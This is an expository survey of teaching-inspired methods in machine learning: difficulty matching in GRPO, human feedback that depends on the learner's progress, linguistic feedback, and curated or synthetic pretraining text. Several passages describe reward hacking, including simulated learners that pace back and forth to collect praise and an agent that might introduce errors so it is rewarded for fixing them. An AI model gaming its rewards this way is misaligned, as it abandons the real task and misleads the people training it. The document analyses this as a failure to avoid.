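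Another solution is to build a network that keeps different subjects apart. Someone who moves from Norway to Sweden has to say "vatten" instead of "vann" for water, but can keep using "bok" for book. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes LCNet, a network designed for situations like this. It infers which context it is in and adds a signal specific to that context, while all contexts share the same main weights.

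Lu and colleagues trained LCNet in turn on four mathematical curves that shared a component. An ordinary network forgot the earlier curves badly, while LCNet forgot them only slightly. A third design, with a separate network for each curve, forgot nothing but had to learn every curve from scratch. In another task, the order of events depended on whether they took place in a café or a bar. People and LCNet both learned this much better in blocks, whereas an ordinary network learned it better from mixed examples.

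### Problems of the right difficulty

In pretraining, sorting text from easy to hard has brought only modest and inconsistent benefits. Difficulty matters more directly in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and a program marks the answers. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. If there are G attempts with marks r₁ to r_G, where 1 is right and 0 is wrong, the advantage of attempt i is

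Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, every mark equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Many versions also divide the advantage by the spread of the marks, but this doesn't help when there is no spread. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) points out that a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point may still affect it, but the marks have no effect.

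*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probabilities of these two outcomes. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed result, the only kind that teaches the model anything, is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Model's success rate on the problem | Chance of a mixed result, 8 attempts | Chance of a mixed result, 64 attempts |
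|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 47% |

How much a model learns from a mix of right and wrong attempts also depends on the share that are right. If k of eight attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 1 − k/8, so their advantages add up to k(1 − k/8). This total is 2 when four attempts are right, but only 0.875 when one or seven are. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) finds that, in general, the total is highest when half the attempts succeed.

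Problems that teach the model nothing can make up much of a training set. In one set of hard problems from the same paper, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 per cent with 16 attempts at each. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models did worse at points in training when a larger share of problems had no correct attempt. This doesn't prove that those problems held the models back, since a weaker model would fail more problems anyway. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports the same difficulty with agents that learn to use software tools.

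*SLAI T-Rex-V2* reports a controlled comparison of several remedies over 200 training updates. The simplest builds on work from 2025 and moves practice away from problems the model has mastered. If the model had got every attempt at a problem right on its last visit, it normally made two attempts the next time instead of eight. The saved attempts went to other problems, up to 16 each. As a result, 90.9 per cent of attempts went to problems the model had not mastered. This method gave the highest final accuracy of those tested, 48.87 per cent.

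Another method, replay, had a much larger effect on the hard training problems. It raised the model's success rate on them late in training from 4.4 to 37.8 per cent. But it did not produce the best final accuracy, so progress on the hard problems is a poor measure of what the model has learned overall. A third method added artificial rewards when all the marks were the same. It sped up learning at first, but the model's answers later grew to 2.3 times as long as those from ordinary training.

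*Max Out GRPO Signal* makes hard problems easier instead of avoiding them. It gives the model the beginning of a correct solution to finish. The model usually succeeds more often with a longer beginning, so the training program can adjust the length until about half the attempts are right. This made many previously unsolved problems useful for training. Even a little help can make a large difference, because with eight attempts, raising the success rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred raises the chance of getting both right and wrong answers from 0.8 to 8 per cent.

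A tutor does something similar when giving a pupil the first line of a proof or skipping exercises the pupil can already do. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* reports an experiment in pretraining where extra practice also helped most with material the model was about to learn. But a tutor who sees the same mistake in eight wrong answers can explain it, whereas GRPO uses only the marks and discards this information. The range of useful difficulty also depends on the number of attempts. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries is nearly useless with eight attempts, but with 64 it gives a mix of right and wrong answers almost half the time. The case for matching difficulty to skill therefore comes from how GRPO compares answers, and it might not apply to a method that learned from the content of a mistake.

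### Praise for improvement

People may mark the same answer differently depending on who wrote it. A teacher might praise a beginner for an essay that would be disappointing from the best pupil in the class. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people treat machine learners this way. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, people gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

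The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. It walked to the goal three times, and the third time it always avoided the green squares but took a detour. Only its earlier behaviour differed between groups. The researchers compared the ratings of the first step on the third walk, which was the same for everyone:

| What the dog had done before | Average rating of the same step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
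| Walked through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Taken the same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Taken the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it was not. The small difference between how they rated a dog that got worse and one that failed to improve was not statistically reliable. But many algorithms for learning from human feedback had assumed that an action would get the same rating whatever the learner usually did, and this assumption was clearly wrong.

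### How a learner can end up collecting praise

Feedback of this kind is a message about how the learner is doing. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, studied what happens when a learner treats the feedback as something to collect. Suppose a dog owner wants Fido to walk along a path into the house, and gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. If Fido takes the biscuits as a sign that he is going the right way, he will reach the house. If he only wants biscuits, he will get more by walking back and forth on the path forever.

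A calculation shows how this works. Suppose each step towards the house earns 1 point, including the last step through the door, which ends the lesson. A step back costs half a point. From the square in front of the door, going in earns 1 point. Stepping back, returning and then going in earns −0.5 + 1 + 1, or 1.5. Each further trip back adds another half point, so a learner that maximises its points has no reason to go in. This remains true if it cares less about later rewards. If each point counts for 90 per cent as much as it would have one step earlier, walking back and forth forever is worth

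(−0.5 + 0.9 × 1) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.1

which is still more than the 1 point for going in. The teacher can prevent this by giving a reward only at the door, or by punishing a step back more than it rewards a step forward.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people do either. Their first experiment used responses from 39 people, who rated single steps by 24 dogs on a three-by-three grid. The dogs had to follow a path to a house and stay out of a garden. The participants also said which combinations of reward and punishment they thought a dog would like. Based on these answers, 36 of the 39 had given feedback that would reward a dog for going round in circles. Another 80 people did a version with either purely physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, or purely verbal feedback. About the same share made this mistake, 36 of 40 with physical feedback and 35 of 40 with verbal feedback.

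People taught in two main ways. Fifteen of the 39 rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, while 16 mostly rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. A dog that wanted rewards could exploit either kind of feedback, but the second kind was especially easy to exploit.

The researchers then had people teach simulated dogs that really learned. Some of the dogs tried to maximise their reward. Others treated feedback as a message about which behaviour the teacher wanted, and used Bayes' rule to work out what it was. One of these started by treating 2,592 possible behaviours as equally likely. In an experiment with 180 people and ten rounds of training, people taught both kinds of dog to stay on the path. But the dogs that maximised reward did not reliably learn to go into the house, because they could earn more by staying outside. The dogs that treated feedback as a message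 learned the whole task much more often. They had the same advantage in a repeat of the experiment that showed the learners as children instead of dogs.

The reward-maximising dogs were able to learn the task. A simulated teacher could train all of them by giving a large reward for entering the house and otherwise only punishing mistakes. Real teachers didn't switch to this strategy when the dogs exploited their praise. They gave reward-maximising dogs no less reward for steps along the path, and gave slightly more to those that planned ahead, although these dogs were the best at exploiting it. Engineers can't count on people to notice and correct this problem, even when people can see what the learner is doing.

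### Feedback as a comparison with the learner's usual behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues' solution was to change how the learner interprets feedback. They proposed that a person's rating resembles an advantage, which compares an action with what the learner usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual throughout. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. If the learner nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1 and deserves praise. Once the learner nearly always takes the best one, the middle action has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1 and deserves criticism. The best action's advantage falls to zero as it becomes a habit, which would explain why people give less praise over time.

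Their algorithm, called COACH, therefore uses the person's feedback f directly as the advantage. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the learner takes action a in situation s. After each action, COACH changes the learner's parameters by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

where α is the learning rate. Praise makes the action more probable and criticism makes it less probable. The learner never predicts future praise or plans how to get more of it. GRPO uses the same principle, except that a program calculates the learner's usual performance by averaging its attempts, while in COACH the person does this by intuition.

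In a test with a wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. An earlier algorithm, TAMER, learned three of them. TAMER treats each rating as an estimate of how good an action is, regardless of what the learner usually does, so praise can make an action less likely. For example, after the trainer gave many rewards for standing still near the ball, a single further reward made the robot move away, because one reward was lower than TAMER's estimate for standing still. With COACH, any praise makes an action more likely. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how to give feedback that suited the algorithm, so the test doesn't show how well COACH would work for other people.

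Evidence from Ho and colleagues also suggests that people's feedback only partly resembles an advantage. In one experiment, 41 people trained a dog that eventually performed perfectly for seven days in a row. Their rewards for steps along the path fell during training, as the theory predicts. But on the day after those seven, the rewards were still around 0.4 on a scale with a maximum of 1, whereas the advantage of a step the dog always took would have been close to zero. Extra praise for a correct habit does little harm in COACH. Praise for any step on the path, whichever way it goes, is more of a problem because it would also make steps in the wrong direction more likely.

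Trainers also differ in what they mean when they give no feedback. For some, silence conveys information, so Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) developed algorithms that take a trainer's strategy into account. A learner that treated silence as a reward of zero would miss that information.

### When people compare a language model's answers

Neither MacGlashan and colleagues nor Ho and colleagues tested people who compare answers from a language model, so their results don't show whether the same problems arise in preference tuning. The mathematics of preference tuning gives some reason to expect that part of the problem would disappear. A reward model usually gives each answer a score r and predicts the rater's choice between answers a and b as

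P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b)))

Only the difference between the two answers' scores affects the prediction, so it stays the same if a rater becomes stricter as the model improves but judges both answers more harshly by the same amount. If raters instead scored each answer separately, for example with stars, growing stricter would make later answers look worse than earlier ones of the same quality.

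Even when raters compare two answers, the model's usual behaviour can still affect their choice. Someone who has just read fifty long-winded answers may choose a short one mainly because it is a relief, and might have chosen differently after fifty answers that were too brief. The reward model would then learn to favour short answers, when the rater only wanted one shorter than usual. The language model would keep maximising the reward model's score even after its answers had become too short. Researchers could test for this by showing raters the same pair of answers after different earlier ones, as MacGlashan and colleagues did with the dog.

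A model is less likely to repeat steps just to collect rewards when it gets a single score for a complete answer, because no step is rewarded separately. The problem could arise with agents that are rewarded for each sign of progress in a long task. For instance, an agent rewarded for every error it fixes could collect more reward by introducing new errors and fixing those too.

### Feedback in words

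A learner can see from a rating how well it did, but not what it did well or badly. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied what people do when they can use words instead. They had 104 teacher-learner pairs play ten rounds of a game in which the learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. Only the teacher could see how many points each shape was worth. After each round, the teacher could send the learner any message.

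Most rounds (63 per cent) included praise or criticism, such as "good job". In 34 per cent, teachers described what was valuable, for instance by saying yellow was bad. They said what the learner should have done, such as going to the top left corner, in only 6 per cent. Teachers mostly gave descriptions at the beginning and moved to praise as the learners improved. When the learners did badly in the sixth round, teachers went back to descriptions. As in the dog experiments, the feedback depended on how well the learner was doing, but these teachers also gave a struggling learner more information.

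Sumers and colleagues then paired 148 other people with three artificial learners. A literal learner classified each message as positive or negative and applied that label to whatever the message was about. A "pragmatic" learner used two further assumptions about how helpful people talk: that a shape mentioned without comment, as in "pink circles", is a good one, and that features the teacher doesn't mention are less worth collecting. The third learner was a small neural network trained on messages from the human pairs.

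On average, the pragmatic learner earned 42.8 per cent of the highest possible score, compared with 34.7 per cent for the literal learner and 35.0 per cent for the network. Human learners earned 44.3 per cent, but they could also see their score after each round. The pragmatic learner's assumptions helped most with descriptions. When Sumers and colleagues tested the learners on descriptions alone, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 per cent and the literal learner 40.6 per cent. These assumptions are a much simpler way to use a teacher's choice of words than a full model of the teacher's reasoning, and they brought the artificial learner close to human performance in this game.

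Whether a teacher should describe or instruct depends on how long the learner will have to manage alone. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, use the example of an expert who takes a beginner to look for mushrooms. "Pick that one" is the best advice for the mushrooms in front of them, but "green ones are usually tasty" will also help on later trips. If the learner will make H choices after hearing the advice, including the present one, its average value is

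U = (1/H) · U(now) + (1 − 1/H) · U(later)

In simulations with a single choice, only that choice counted, and instructions earned the highest possible reward. With ten choices, the later ones had 90 per cent of the weight, and descriptions did better than instructions.

A learner that knows this can infer more from what it hears. A description probably concerns something important in general if the teacher expects the learner to work alone for a long time, but it may be relevant only to the present choice if the teacher will be there for the next one. A learner that misjudges the teacher's expectations could draw the wrong conclusion, so Sumers and colleagues built one that infers both what the teacher values and how far ahead the teacher is thinking. In an experiment, it used people's advice to work out what they valued.

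## Textbooks, children's language and other selected texts

Teachers also decide what their pupils read, and they mostly pick texts written to teach. Since 2023, many developers of language models have tried something similar by searching the web for pages that resemble lessons or having one model write textbooks for another. The text goes into pretraining or midtraining, so any benefit has to come through in-weight learning.

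### Phi-1 and its exercises

The idea became well known through phi-1, a small Microsoft model that writes Python programs. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that most code on the web would frustrate a student. Many files make no sense without other files, only set up menus, or hide their logic in undocumented functions. They expected a model to learn more from material that was "clear, self-contained, instructive, and balanced".

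About 6 billion tokens of the researchers' training data were real code from the web. To select it, they had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code samples on how useful they would be to a student learning basic programming, trained a small classifier to predict these ratings, and kept the code the classifier rated highly. GPT-3.5 wrote the rest, which was just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. A model tends to write nearly the same textbook each time it gets the same request, so the researchers varied the topics and intended readers of the textbooks, and the function names in the exercises.

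Phi-1 had 1.3 billion parameters and trained for four days on eight processors. It solved 50.6 per cent of HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model completes a short Python function from a description. StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion parameters and about 1 trillion tokens of training, solved 33.6 per cent. Results for a 350-million-parameter version show where the gain came from:

| Training material | HumanEval score |
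|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.2% |
| Filtered code | 17.7% |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1% |
| Filtered code and textbooks, then exercises | 45% |

The filter helped even though the model trained on unfiltered code took more than twice as many training steps. The textbooks added only 2.4 points, while the exercises added about 25. Similarly, in experiments with grammar books, models have learned mostly from the example sentences. Phi-1's exercises had the same form as the test, a description followed by a function to complete, so critics suspected that its score came mainly from practice on test-like problems.

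Gunasekar and colleagues found no exercise that copied a test problem. They also deleted exercises that resembled a test problem, up to 354,000 of about 880,000, and retrained the model on the rest. Its score fell to about 45 per cent, still above the 41.5 per cent that StarCoder reached with a helpful prompt.

Their more detailed results are less favourable. By the strictest measure of similarity, 71 test problems had a match among the exercises. The original phi-1 solved 81.7 per cent of these and StarCoder 57.7 per cent. On the other 93 problems, phi-1 solved 26.9 per cent and StarCoder 29.0 per cent, so phi-1's whole lead came from problems similar to its exercises. On 50 deliberately unusual new problems, which GPT-4 graded, phi-1 scored 52 per cent and StarCoder 51. This is practically a tie, though Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score significantly higher. Tying with a model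 twelve times larger is still impressive and supports the claim that selected material makes training more efficient, but it doesn't show that phi-1 was better at programming.

Later phi models raised similar doubts. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested many models on 1,205 new school maths problems, written to match a popular older set. Phi models were among those that did worse on the new problems than on the old ones, which suggests they had fitted the old test too closely. The worst models scored 8 per cent lower on the new problems, but even they could solve some of them.

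### What the later phi models changed

Microsoft trained three versions of its next model, phi-1.5, on different mixes of text. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the version trained only on filtered web text scored 17.2 per cent on HumanEval, the one trained without web text scored 34.1, and the one trained on both scored 41.4. Generated text was therefore much better for programming than web text, but it worked best combined with web text. The web-only version also outperformed every existing model of its size, including one trained on the full web collection from which phi-1.5's developers had picked 15 per cent, so some of the benefit did not depend on generated textbooks.

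By the time of phi-4, the team had tested a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text, and the result led them to rethink the role of web text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, whose own experiments are described below, summarise the team's position as being that synthetic text particularly helps reasoning in long training runs but can weaken a model's factual knowledge and make it hallucinate more. The team also removed test questions from the training data more thoroughly. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) shows phi-4 doing better than much larger models of the time on American mathematics competitions from November 2024. The problems were new, so leaked test questions alone do not explain its mathematical ability.

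### From a model's ratings to a filter

The phi team did not release its training data, but other groups have published the same kind of filter. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how researchers extracted FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, from 15 trillion tokens of web text.

They first had Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, rate 460,000 random pages on a scale from 0 to 5. A page earned one point for each of five criteria it met. It got the first point for any basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements. It got a third if it was coherent and introduced ideas from the school curriculum, and a fourth if it resembled a textbook chapter, perhaps with exercises. They asked the model to judge value for schoolchildren because it might otherwise have favoured technical pages such as research abstracts.

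Running such a large model on the whole web would cost far too much, so the researchers trained a cheap imitation. An existing small network turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its content and style. The filter then calculates

score = w · e(page) + b

where e(page) is the embedding, and the weights w and the constant b are all that the filter has to learn from Llama's ratings. The program rounds the score to a whole number and keeps the page if the result is at least 3. On 50,000 rated pages that the researchers had held back, the filter's decisions had an F1 score of 82 per cent. F1 combines two measures, how many of the pages it kept Llama had also rated 3 or more, and how many of those highly rated pages it found. It therefore measures agreement with Llama, and says nothing about whether Llama was right.

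Filtering the 15 trillion tokens at a threshold of 3 took 6,000 processor-hours and left 1.3 trillion, less than 9 per cent. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), so raising it to 3 removes about three-quarters of those.

### Better at exams, worse at ordinary talk

The FineWeb researchers tested the filter by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, with and without the filter applied. Filtering raised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, from 33 to 37 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the margin above chance grew by half, from 8 to 12 points. On ARC, a set of school science questions, scores rose from 46 to 57 per cent.

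Not every test improved in this way. The researchers settled on a threshold of 3 as a compromise between academic tests and others such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They also measured perplexity on many kinds of text (lower is better):

| Text | Trained on all pages | Trained on educational pages |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
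| Wikipedia on mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 |

The filter reduced the share of pages about business, entertainment and travel, and increased the share about education, history and culture. The model trained on the filtered pages became better at predicting academic prose and worse at predicting how people talk. Its predictions of research papers improved a lot even though the rating instructions focused on material for schoolchildren, so the filter probably selects for an expository style more than for a particular school level.

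Filtering web text for educational value does not always work best. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports a large comparison of ways to select web text, in which every model of a given size trained with the same settings. The best method was a simple word-based classifier trained to distinguish random web pages from two kinds of text: instructions with responses, and popular answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. After 280 billion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the text it selected scored 50.8 per cent on MMLU, compared with 37.3 per cent for one trained on FineWeb-Edu. *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024) compared the two methods on Chinese text and found the reverse ranking.

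The winning classifier worked better with the instructions and simple explanations as its examples of good text than with more respectable sources. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect, the average over 22 tasks was 35.7 with examples from Wikipedia, 37.5 with a mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and 41.0 with the instructions and explanations. Instructions and explanations are both teaching material in a sense, since someone asks and someone else answers. But many of the test tasks are also questions, so the classifier may have succeeded by finding text in the format of the test.

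### What people think a model should read

Careful human readers might select better text than a filter that only imitates a judgment of quality. The DataComp-LM researchers tested this with 16 graduate students and professors of artificial intelligence. These readers judged whether 499 random web documents would be useful for training a language model, with three people judging each document. For example, a recipe for noodles with mushrooms counted as good, and a list of times for a telephone prayer line counted as bad. On average, two readers agreed 71 per cent of the time.

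The researchers then checked how well each automatic filter agreed with the majority, and found that closer agreement did not go with better models. The filter closest to human opinion used a language model to judge whether a document would be helpful. Given one document that people had called good and one they had called bad, it ranked the good one higher 82 per cent of the time. Yet a model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5 on the 22 tasks, while several of the simple word classifiers led to scores above 31. The word classifiers that led to the best and worst scores agreed with people equally well, at about 73 per cent.

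*DataComp-LM* suggests that human curators may choose too narrow a range of documents. The evidence is indirect, because the readers judged only 499 documents, far too few to train a model on, and nobody trained one on text that people had picked. The readers also relied on intuition and could not see how their choices affected a model. People who taught the simulated robot in Cakmak and Thomaz's experiments had the same difficulty until they received instructions derived from its algorithm.

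### Generated textbooks and rephrased web pages

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Meta, compared generated textbooks with other text more systematically than the phi team had. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, they trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, with unfiltered web text as the baseline. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote two main kinds of synthetic text. It used keywords from web pages to write textbook chapters of about 450 tokens, often with exercises, and it rephrased existing web pages, either in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers.

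The researchers measured each model's loss on ordinary English text from many sources. Models trained only on textbooks had a notably higher loss than those trained on web text, especially in short runs. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text. But at larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

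The size of that speed-up is easier to judge from the formula that Kang and colleagues fitted to their results. For a model of fixed size trained on D tokens,

loss = B / D^β + E

where B and β depend on the kind of text, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. If β were 0.3, for instance, ten times as much text would halve the part of the loss above E. Progress by adding text is slow, so even a moderate fall in the loss saves a great deal of training.

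Textbooks also did better in a mixture. Models trained on one-third textbooks overtook those trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two-thirds textbooks stayed behind. In a finer search, the best share of textbooks was often below 5 per cent for small models with little data, and rose with scale. The best share of pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia was consistently about 30 per cent. Text rephrased by an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text rephrased by a 3-billion one, but using a 70-billion one brought no further improvement.

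These results don't necessarily contradict the phi models' success, because the two teams measured different things. Phi-1's scores came from programming tests, while Kang and colleagues left code and mathematics out of their measurements and gave the models no exams. The FineWeb-Edu model had higher exam scores but also higher perplexity on ordinary web text, and the textbooks might have had both effects here. The experiment is also a weak test of long, carefully planned teaching material, because a 450-token chapter is closer in length to a page than to a textbook.

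### What a textbook leaves out

Narrow coverage is one likely reason for the textbooks' high loss. Kang and colleagues found that a model's loss rose on words that were common in the test texts but rare in its training text, including some Danish and Turkish words and the blank line between paragraphs. Synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text. But coverage can be only part of the explanation, because unfiltered web text had the widest vocabulary and the word frequencies closest to the test texts, and mixtures still did better.

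Textbooks may also state a fact too few times. A pupil can reread a definition, ask about it and use it in exercises, so the author needs to state it only once. A network changes its weights only a little with each example, so it may need to be trained on the fact many times. Variety matters too. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who also worked on phi-1, trained models on biographies of invented people. The models could answer questions about these people reliably only if training had presented the facts in varied forms, such as paraphrases or reordered sentences. This might explain why rephrased text works well as a supplement, but Kang and colleagues did not test this.

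Authors also omit what they expect readers to know already, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme noted that "murdered" is more common in text than "breathed" or "blinked", so word counts alone are a poor guide to how often people do things.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 95 per cent of bananas are yellow and 5 per cent are green. Writers mention the colour of one yellow banana in a hundred, because readers assume it anyway, but of 40 green ones in a hundred. For every 1,000 bananas in the text, then, there are about 10 mentions of a yellow banana and 20 of a green one. A literal learner that only counted these phrases would conclude that two-thirds of bananas are green. In general,

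frequency in text = frequency in the world × probability that a writer mentions it

and a learner could correct for the second factor if it knew why writers mention things. That is the same kind of inference as a child's conclusion that a toy has no functions beyond the one the teacher showed.

Language models seem to make part of this correction. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020), Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi found that models estimated common but rarely mentioned events better than the bias in their training text would suggest, though they overestimated very rare ones. None of the studies of textbook training measured how much textbooks leave out compared with other text. Such omissions could explain why educational filters gave worse results on everyday scenes, but a shortage of everyday topics would explain it just as well.

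### Speech to children

Claire Bergey and colleagues found in 2020 that parents, too, mostly mention an object's unusual features, even though their children know very little. They do so somewhat less with very young children. Speech to children also uses short sentences, a small vocabulary and frequent repetition, which could help a learner. It seems to be enough for a child, who becomes fluent after hearing thousands of times fewer words than a large language model is trained on.

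Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, tested whether the language children hear explains how efficiently they learn language. They trained two small networks, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on about 29 million words from each of five sources. One was CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children, about 90 per cent of them aged two to five. Another was TinyDialogues, conversations with children of 2, 5, 10 and 15 that GPT-4 wrote for the study. In the grammar test, the networks chose the correct sentence from pairs that differ in one point of grammar, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The meaning test measured how well a network's word-similarity scores correlate with people's judgements.

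| Training text | GPT-2, grammar | GPT-2, meaning | RoBERTa, grammar | RoBERTa, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech with children | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| Generated dialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| Mixture of sources | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

Training on real speech with children gave no special advantage, even though other researchers had designed the grammar test for models of child language. Real speech came last on meaning with both networks.

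Feng and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on the conversations in order of the children's age. With the real conversations, it scored 75.6 per cent on grammar in age order, 77.6 in reverse order and 76.9 in random order. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Most teams in the BabyLM competition also gained nothing consistent from easy-to-hard order. The order of lines within a conversation mattered a little more. Shuffling the lines of the real conversations lowered grammar scores by about 1 point for GPT-2 and 2.4 for RoBERTa, even though the test uses only single sentences. It also damaged what the networks learned about meaning. Shuffling the generated dialogues did little or no harm, perhaps because their lines average 13 words, compared with about four in the real ones, and each makes more sense alone.

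Feng and colleagues conclude that children probably learn efficiently because of how they learn rather than because their data is better. Their results are evidence against the idea that a transcript of parents' speech is ideal training text. But a transcript leaves out the room, the tone of voice and whatever the parent is pointing at. A parent also chooses each sentence in response to what a particular child has just said or misunderstood. The network is therefore trained on lessons adapted to a different learner, and a teaching set that is perfect for one learner can be poor for another.

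Earlier studies were more favourable. Haga, Fukatsu and colleagues (2024), in *BabyLM Challenge*, cite work by Philip Huebner and colleagues in which a small network trained on 5 million words of speech to children matched the grammatical ability of one trained on 30 billion words. This shows such speech can be enough for basic grammar, though other text might be too.

Haga and colleagues isolated one habit of parents, saying the same thing several times in slightly different ways ("You can put the animals there. Can you put them there?"). They had a language model write groups of such sentences and mixed them with real speech to children in varying proportions. Replacing all the real speech with these groups lowered GPT-2's score on a grammar test from 60.8 to 57.8 per cent when each group formed a single training example, but raised it to 61.6 per cent when the sentences of a group came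 in successive training steps. With single examples, scores were mostly higher after the researchers shuffled the sentences, which broke up the groups. Repetition in new words may therefore help a network a little, but a network doesn't seem to need the repetitions side by side, whereas a child might.

### Teaching structure, topic and cleanliness

A good textbook page differs from an average web page in at least three ways. It has no advertisements or garbled text, it covers subjects that appear in exams, and it explains them for learners. Only the last difference is teaching, but a filter for educational value selects for all three.

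Cleaner text probably accounts for much of the benefit of filtering. *DataComp-LM* found that adding Wikipedia, books and other well-regarded sources improved training on lightly filtered web text by 1.4 to 2.2 points, but lowered the score by 1.2 points when the web text had already passed the best filter. If books had a special value as teaching material, they should have helped in both cases. In the speech experiments, the transcripts of real children contain false starts and transcription errors, while GPT-4's dialogues are tidy, so the generated dialogues' advantage may have little to do with how people talk to children. But cleanliness doesn't explain everything, since Kang and colleagues' rewritten web pages were presumably cleaner than the originals, and training on them alone was still no faster.

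Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence on topic in *LittleLearner*. They filtered FineWeb-Edu further, keeping only text at the level of American elementary schools, which children leave at about 11. To exclude anything harder, they used a filter so strict that it also rejected about two-thirds of genuine elementary-school material. They trained models on the remaining 88 billion tokens and compared them with models of the same size trained on all of FineWeb-Edu.

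On elementary-school mathematics, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) did better when trained on the restricted text. The researchers suggest this was because no algebra or calculus competed for its limited capacity. The advantage disappeared at larger sizes. On problems for 13-year-olds, models trained on the restricted text failed almost completely at every size. Even with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the largest (5 billion parameters) solved fewer than half as many as its counterpart. Reinforcement learning did not close the gap, even when the practice problems included harder material. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, the model answered that it was a cat with two faces.

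Text for schoolchildren therefore taught the models mainly its own subject matter and gave them no general foundation to build on. The models also didn't learn skills in the order schools teach them. The largest one was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit numbers, although pupils have to master single-digit division first. An educational filter probably raises exam scores partly because a larger share of the remaining text is about the subjects the exams cover.

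To measure the effect of structure, an experiment has to keep the words the same and change only how they are arranged. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, came close to this. They built 686,000 textbooks on more than 15,000 subjects by collecting web passages on each subject, having a model plan a table of contents, and having another write each section from the passages. These books then supplied 8 per cent of the midtraining text of a 30-billion-parameter model, in several arrangements. The scores are averages over 28 tests:

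| Book portion of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole generated textbooks | 55.90 |
| The same sections as separate documents | 54.88 |
| Sections from different books joined together | 54.89 |
| Source passages rewritten one by one, without a plan | 54.73 |
| The ordinary books used before | 54.81 |

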